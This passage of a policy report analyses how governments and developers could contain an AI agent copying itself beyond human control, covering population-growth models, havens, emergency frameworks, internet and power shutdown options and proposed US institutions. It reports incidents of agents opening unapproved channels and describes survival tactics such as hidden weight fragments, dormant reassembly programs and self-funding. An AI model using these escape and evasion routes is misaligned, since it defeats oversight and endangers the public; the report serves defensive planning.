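If *b* is 0.10, as for the agent that earned $528 a day, defenders have to remove more than about 9 per cent of all copies every day to make the number of copies fall. They can remove copies only from machines whose owners cooperate. If those owners remove 15 per cent of the copies on their machines each day, their machines must make up more than 0.0909 / 0.15, or about 61 per cent, of the total. With 70 per cent, the number of copies halves in about 44 days. With 50 per cent, it doubles in about 40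 days.

These results assume that the copies stay evenly spread, so that new ones keep landing on cooperating owners' machines. The outcome is very different if each new copy starts with the same type of owner as the copy that made it. If 700 of 1,000 copies are on cooperating owners' machines and 300 are on the machines of owners who do nothing, the 700 shrink by 6.5 per cent a day (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935), while the 300 grow by 10 per cent a day.

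The total falls to about 971 over the first three days, and officials might think the response is working, but then it rises. After 30 days there are about 93 copies on the cooperating machines and more than 5,200 on the others. If the copies had stayed evenly spread, the same effort by the same owners would have left a total of about 626. The uncooperative owners' machines have become a haven, and the total now depends mainly on how many copies are there, however thoroughly everyone else cleans up. Those copies could also spread back to the cleaned machines.

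No haven could sustain this growth for long. At eight chips each, 5,200 copies would need about 42,000 chips, and the rent would be $2.5 million a day. An indifferent hosting company might have a few hundred suitable chips. A large country that refuses to cooperate, perhaps because it believes that its rival sent the agent, is a more serious haven. Defenders can then try to disconnect the country, an emergency measure that would itself be very disruptive, or reduce *b* by cutting off the agent's income. Cutting off income works even inside a haven if the agent's customers or payment companies are outside it. If *b* fell to 0.02, defenders would have to remove only about 2 per cent of the copies a day, and cooperating owners would need to own about 13 per cent of the machines, again assuming an even spread.

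CNAS takes its model for organising the owners from the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers that formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm. The group largely prevented the worm's makers from sending it new instructions, but millions of computers remained infected for years because their owners never cleaned them. This was tolerable because the worm could do little without its makers. An AI agent can decide its own next steps, so any remaining copies could keep working and multiplying. A new coalition would therefore have to reach the owners that the Conficker group did not, including those who lose nothing by leaving a machine infected.

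### Why a human group is easier to end

Defenders have to keep removing copies of an agent until none can run, whereas arrests can leave a gang too weak to continue even if some members remain free. A gang that loses nine of its ten members has probably lost its contacts, much of its knowledge and the trust that held it together. The last member may give up, and recruiting replacements would take months. If defenders remove nine in ten copies of an agent, each remaining copy may still have all the skills of the original. If their number then grew by 10 per cent a day, it would recover in about 24 days. Removing 99 per cent would add only about another 24 days.

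Even stopping every running copy of an agent may not be permanent. Stored weights cost very little to keep, and although they do nothing on their own, a person or another program with a copy can start the agent again long afterward.

Governments can also make a deal with a human group. The group's leaders can order members to stop, and members who want a normal life have a reason to accept a pardon. A government could in theory offer an AI agent a deal too, such as a guaranteed place to run if it ends its attacks. But one copy might be unable to commit the others to the deal, and officials would have no reliable way to check that every copy had stopped. The offer would also reward the agent for escaping, which might encourage later agents to try.

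The contrast is only partial. Ransomware gangs break up and their affiliates join other gangs, as DarkSide's affiliates could after it supposedly retired. An agent also depends on its servers more than a hacker depends on his computer. A hacker can live quietly on savings for years with his computer switched off, but an agent that stops paying for its servers stops running and cannot restart itself.

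### Could such an agent keep going?

Thickstun objects that the strongest models need massive data centres. Training them does, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Hugging Face, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. One loaded model can also do the reasoning for many agents at once. If 50 agents shared the example's $480-a-day server, each would cost $9.60 a day. The objection is still strong against very large populations of agents and against the most powerful models, whose weights are secret, but it does not rule out a few hundred agents running on a weaker model.

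A more promising objection is that an agent that grew quickly would leave a lot of bills and payment records and would probably attract attention. The record of 2026 is mixed, though, since OpenAI's staff did not understand the June alert and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Those cases suggest that the traces exist but people may fail to act on them. Ee and colleagues want governments to fund better ways to recognise autonomous agents, and they describe their report's countermeasures as starting points that nobody has yet validated.

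An agent's income may be its weakest point. It would have to earn enough every day from customers who could leave, on platforms that could ban it. Investigators would pursue any money it stole. No agent is publicly known to have supported itself this way for long, and in the example, a 10 per cent loss of income made the population shrink.

One large theft would make daily income much less important. If an agent could spend the $3.4 billion that nobody froze or recovered after the Binance theft, it could run 1,000 copies at $480 a day each for about 19 years. An agent that needed people to launder the money, as the Binance thieves did, would again have human helpers whom the police could reach.

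## Emergency plans for an AI outside human control, and who would bear their cost

If an AI agent kept itself running without an owner, someone would have to decide how to stop it and how much disruption the public should accept. Security teams already have a routine for break-ins, and since 2025 several researchers have adapted it to this case. The measures they discuss range from fairly cheap automatic off switches to shutting down power grids. So far, governments have mainly required AI developers to assess and report risks.

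### What changes at each step

NIST, the American standards agency, described the usual routine for responding to a hack in a 2012 guide. A team prepares in advance, detects and analyses an intrusion, contains it, removes the attacker, restores its systems and reviews what went wrong. The police may meanwhile pursue whoever was responsible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a May 2026 framework by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, starts from this routine. An agent outside human control would complicate every step.

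| Step | Ordinary break-in | AI agent outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The victim's monitoring finds an intruder | The developer may see the first signs, before there is a victim |
| Verify | Investigators confirm the break-in | They also have to establish that nobody is directing the agent or able to stop it |
| Contain | The victim isolates its own machines | Many owners have to cut off computers, networks or power |
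| Remove | The victim deletes malicious software and changes passwords | Defenders also search for stored copies of the model |
| Recover | The victim restores its systems from backups | Reconnecting too early may let the agent start again |
| Pursue | Police look for the attackers and their money | Police look for people who released or helped the agent, and courts examine the developer's conduct |

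Containment changes the most. When an agent is spread over rented and hijacked computers, most of the people who would have to switch something off have not been attacked themselves. Gruetzemacher lists five things that a widespread AI system would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. They are roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

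RAND published its first plan for AI loss-of-control incidents a year before the Hugging Face break-in. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most.

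Under these plans, developers would do much of the immediate work. Each developer should decide in advance who must be told about a warning and what happens next, practise this regularly and prepare containment measures it can use quickly. Governments should agree on a definition with developers, track compute, protect employees who report problems and consider making incident reports mandatory. Government AI institutes would help coordinate the response across industries and borders.

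OpenAI's misreading of the June 2026 alert supports the emphasis on deciding in advance. A rule to stop any test in which agents open an unapproved channel would have worked even though the staff did not understand the message board. It would also interrupt harmless tests, so researchers would lose some time.

Somani and colleagues did not propose a numerical threshold. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer one in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the work of an AI safety organisation. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

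- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and its cost stays below about $1.4 billion.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A 2011 American government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation to get the $1.4 billion.

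The figure helps to rank scenarios but would be a poor trigger for an emergency response. The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance was more than four times that amount, yet it was over within four hours and nobody had to shut down a network. Defenders have the best chance of stopping an agent when it has just copied its weights to one rented server, but at that point it may not have cost anybody anything. The Apollo chart cannot show such a case because it uses the same cost estimate for an event's severity and for the difficulty of interrupting it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ and leave this for future research.

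The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* bases its warning levels on where people observe the behaviour. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems people use, or several research findings pointing to the same problem. Officials can use these levels to catch an agent before it causes a large loss. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test and reached a real company's servers, so they might have argued about the level during the attack.

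The number of emergencies also depends on how loss of control is defined. Stix and colleagues quote a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that counts an AI system as out of control if, among other things, it acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope. Most of the 80 or more occasions on which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents would probably qualify. Perhaps none would qualify under the definition Gruetzemacher takes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A broad definition suits a reporting duty, because regulators can learn from small incidents, but a power to close data centres needs a much narrower one.

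### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, no AI system is trying to escape human control. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money so quickly that people cannot intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that people can no longer switch it off. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to how people respond.

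The right response to an accident is a circuit-breaker, which interrupts a process automatically and is easy to reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Against an adversary, officials should escalate, authorising stronger and stronger measures and keeping each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

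| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic off switches, isolated environments, human approval of important steps | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the agent |
| 1: significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on compute | Dividing or closing networks, denying compute, a coordinated international response |
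| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links between them | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Class 0 can include closing a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects that closing two or three would rarely be enough, because an agent that has left one data centre has probably spread much further. A government may therefore have to go straight from a measure that affects one company to one that affects a whole region.

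The framework does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary, a distinction Gruetzemacher acknowledges is very important. After OpenAI's restart in early July, the agents soon built a new message board, which shows the danger of guessing wrong. Officials who are unsure could start with the quick measures used for accidents but delay the reset until they have checked for an adversary. The delay would hurt the system's users somewhat, but much less than a second outbreak would.

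Human attackers could also exploit automatic breakers. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to disconnect the system by default if they are tampered with, so that a rogue AI cannot disable them. A gang could then shut down a system by damaging its breaker. That may be acceptable for an advertising system but not for a hospital's.

An adversarial agent could also survive containment. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many people's phones and home computers and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the model when the authorities are lifting restrictions. The restarted agent would probably be very slow, but it would have learned from its first attempt. As the growth example showed, a few surviving copies could be enough to restore a large population.

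Defenders would have to find these copies before reconnecting the machines, or reconnect the machines in a limited "safe mode" while they check. The surest methods are to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival.

### Nuclear pulses, an internet shutdown and AI that hunts AI

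*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by the RAND scientist Vermeer (2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would probably be better when the authorities know where the AI is running.

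The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. One explosion at the best height produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The pulses might also fail to disable the AI's hardware. Large data centres may be well shielded, because a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside it about tenfold. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could leave people without electricity while much of the AI's hardware survived. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be a viable option.

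Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
- **The address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more practical target. Other computers keep copies of the records, however, and most lookups would fail only after about a day.
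- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

Attacking the domain name system, the internet's address book, could hurt people more than the AI, because people rely on names while software can use the numeric addresses directly. All three methods would disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of infrastructure. None would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and responders would have to search for it without the internet.

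The last option is to use other software against the AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would find the AI and delete it. This second version might have entire data centres to run on, while the AI had to take whatever computing power it could find. But it might have to be as independent as the AI it was targeting, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would save them for the removal stage, since they do not immediately cut off what the AI needs to run.

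Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. This is partly because the scenario is extreme, with the AI already everywhere and the United States having to act alone. An agent on a few hundred servers would be much easier to stop if the servers' owners had agreed beforehand to help. Vermeer also considers planning with partners before a crisis more promising than acting alone during one.

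### The political cost of a shutdown

Arrests and sanctions mostly hurt the attackers, but a network shutdown hurts everyone who uses the network. Because that includes people the agent would never have affected, a shutdown can look like a mistake even when it is worthwhile.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. Officials should also allow for false alarms and for shutdowns that only partly work. A shutdown that causes damage *C* is then worthwhile if *q* × *e* × *L* > *C*, where *q* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* is the damage the incident would cause if nobody acts, and *e* is the share of that damage the shutdown would prevent.

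Suppose that shutting down a cloud region costs $2 billion, the alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and a real agent would cause $10 billion of harm, of which the shutdown would prevent 80 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $2.4 billion, which exceeds the cost, so officials should order the shutdown. But in seven cases out of ten there is no agent, and the public has paid $2 billion for a false alarm. In the other three cases, people see the $2 billion cost and the $2 billion of harm that the shutdown failed to prevent, but not the $8 billion of harm it prevented.

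An official who orders the shutdown can expect lawsuits and hearings, while one who waits can say, often truthfully, that the evidence was unclear. Legislators therefore have a strong reason to decide beforehand who may order a shutdown, what evidence is enough, how long the order lasts and which services stay connected. After a false alarm, it is also easier to defend an official who followed an agreed rule than one who improvised.

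International agreements need preparation too. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends keeping draft agreements ready for particular situations, because starting from scratch would probably take too long. Governments may still refuse to sign, but they would not have to write the text during the emergency.

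Who pays for the shutdown also affects how developers behave. If the developer of an escaped agent had to compensate everyone who lost money in the shutdown, it would have a strong incentive to prevent escapes. But once an agent had escaped, the developer would also have a reason to delay reporting it, in the hope of solving the problem quietly. A fund that all large developers pay into beforehand would weaken that reason, because reporting the escape would add little to the developer's bill. The fund would also weaken the incentive to be careful, unless developers with poor security paid more.

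Governments can reduce the cost of a shutdown by preparing for it. Gruetzemacher recommends backup power and reserves of food and medicine, and argues that leaders are more likely to act if they know the public can cope. In the example, officials should close the cloud region only if the alarm has more than a 25 per cent chance of being real. If preparations halve the cost to $1 billion, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, so officials can act earlier.

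Gruetzemacher adds that such preparations may deter a hostile AI by making its success less certain. This would be deterrence by denial, and it would work only if the AI planned far enough ahead to take the preparations into account. The food reserves would be useful in a flood or a war anyway.

### Who would run the response

Two recent proposals for new American institutions respond to different threats. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion centre, where government agencies and AI companies would combine what they know. Hersman is mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, particularly for biological weapons. She describes the June dispute over Anthropic's models as a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared facts or routine.

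CNAS made the other proposal in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn*, CNAS's Maria Dooling, Ben Hayum and Paul Scharre want the FBI to set up a dedicated unit to detect and stop uncontrolled AI activity. They think a serious threat could be months rather than years away.

The two institutions would need information to move in different directions. To prevent misuse, companies need the government's secret intelligence about who is trying to obtain dangerous capabilities, while the government needs the developer's records to stop an escaped agent. Companies have more interest in receiving intelligence than in handing over evidence of their own mistakes. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to obtain those records.

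The FBI has relevant experience for the job CNAS wants to give it. Victims already report attacks to it, it can seek court orders, and it traced the Colonial ransom. But its investigators usually look for a person to charge, and they may have to stop an uncontrolled agent before anyone knows who is responsible. The bureau would need staff who can read an agent's records and recognise its copies, and help from abroad when the servers are outside the United States.

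That expertise would most naturally come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main technical body for advanced AI. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) puts CAISI's annual funding at about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK AI Security Institute. Three American think tanks recommend funding CAISI at between $59 million and $100 million. CNAS's December proposal would also give CAISI legal authority to evaluate models before release.

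The same proposal assigns tasks to several other existing bodies. The National Security Agency and CISA would use advanced AI to find flaws in government networks. The Commerce Department would work with companies to identify computers around the world that an AI agent could copy itself onto. NIST would write standards for checking customers' identities, and the Commerce and Treasury departments would make those standards mandatory for services that AI agents often use.

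Existing agencies could therefore handle most of this work if they had more staff and clearer powers. A new unit would mainly help by making one group responsible, as when the Department of Energy gave Colonial Pipeline a single contact in 2021. But the unit could also become one more office for a company to call during an emergency. Congress would still have to decide who can order a cloud company to disconnect its customers.

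The measures adopted apply mostly to developers. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers have to assess and reduce. China has gone further in planning for emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) records that a Chinese national standards committee drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025.

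In the United States, the fusion centre, the FBI unit and CAISI's new powers are still proposals. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, is also still a proposal. It would require companies to disclose significant AI incidents. CNAS also wants the White House to extend its oversight of AI models to those that companies use only internally. The current oversight would not cover a model like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

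### Measures against people, AI agents or both

Many of the proposed measures are worth taking whichever threat appears, because they would help against both people with AI tools and AI agents acting on their own. The table shows where each one helps and who would pay for it first.

| Measure | Against people using AI | Against an AI agent on its own | Who pays first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
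| Fixing known flaws and dividing networks | Yes | Yes | Owners of computers | Standard advice |
| Backup systems and reserves of food and medicine | Yes | Yes | Governments and infrastructure owners | US plans unclear |
| Protecting model weights | Yes, against theft | Yes, against self-copying | Developers | Recommended by Somani and colleagues |
| Identity checks for buyers of compute | Yes | Yes, unless a person signs up for it | Cloud companies | Wider checks proposed |
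| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Developers | State laws; federal bill |
| Shutdown by the developer | If they use its models | While the agent runs on its machines | Developers and their customers | In use |
| Intelligence about hostile groups | Yes | Only if people released or help it | Governments | Fusion centre proposed |
| Arrests and sanctions | Yes | Only against its helpers | Governments | In use |
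| Circuit-breakers on fast AI systems | Little | Yes, mainly for accidents | Operators and their customers | Used in other industries |
| Searching for dormant copies | Little | Yes | Owners of devices | Proposed |
| Nuclear pulses or a global internet shutdown | No | Doubtful | Everyone | Studied |

Measures that work against both people with AI tools and AI agents acting on their own are the safest to start with, because the money is not wasted if no agent ever escapes. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, makes this argument for the most extreme case. Defences that could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also stop a hostile state, or a company that tried to seize power with an AI it controlled. Controls inside a laboratory lack this advantage, because the people in charge of the laboratory can remove them.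 The essay acknowledges that defences against a superintelligent AI would be hard to build.

Voluntary advice is unlikely to be enough, because the people who pay for these shared measures often receive only a small part of the benefit.

Measures that work only against AI agents tend to be the least developed. For example, nobody has shown that defenders could find dormant copies of an agent on millions of home devices. Governments can fund research on these problems fairly cheaply without paying for large systems that may not work.

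### Do AI plans take money from basic security?

Many security specialists would spend the money elsewhere. CSIS warned in spring 2026 that defenders who concentrate on hypothetical AI attacks and neglect ordinary ones "risk preparing for the wrong fight". After the summer's break-ins, Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts still thought established security controls and policies could largely manage the threat.

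Most organisations should put basic security before plans for a rogue AI. A town council with $100,000 to spend should buy a second login step and tested backups before paying a consultant for such a plan. The council cannot disable an agent running on someone else's servers, and an agent trying to break into its network will probably look for the same forgotten accounts as a criminal gang would.

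It is less convincing as advice to governments and AI developers. Even with better passwords, they would still have to decide when a test must stop, who may close a data centre and how to check that an agent is gone. These decisions take lawyers, exercises and staff time, which cost little compared with securing a country's computers. Even the highest recommended budget for CAISI would add only about $90 million a year, and some of that would pay for work on human misuse.

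Another reply is that AI incidents may happen often. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's AI strategy. If incidents become a regular problem, a country that can keep its hospitals and payments working through them will benefit more from AI than one that has to stop everything each time. On this view, much of the spending on AI emergencies is spending on basic security.

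The objection is strongest against expensive preparations for the scenario Vermeer studied, in which an AI has already spread everywhere. Money for AI systems to hunt it down would be better spent closing the routes an agent could spread through, since a criminal gang could use many of them today.
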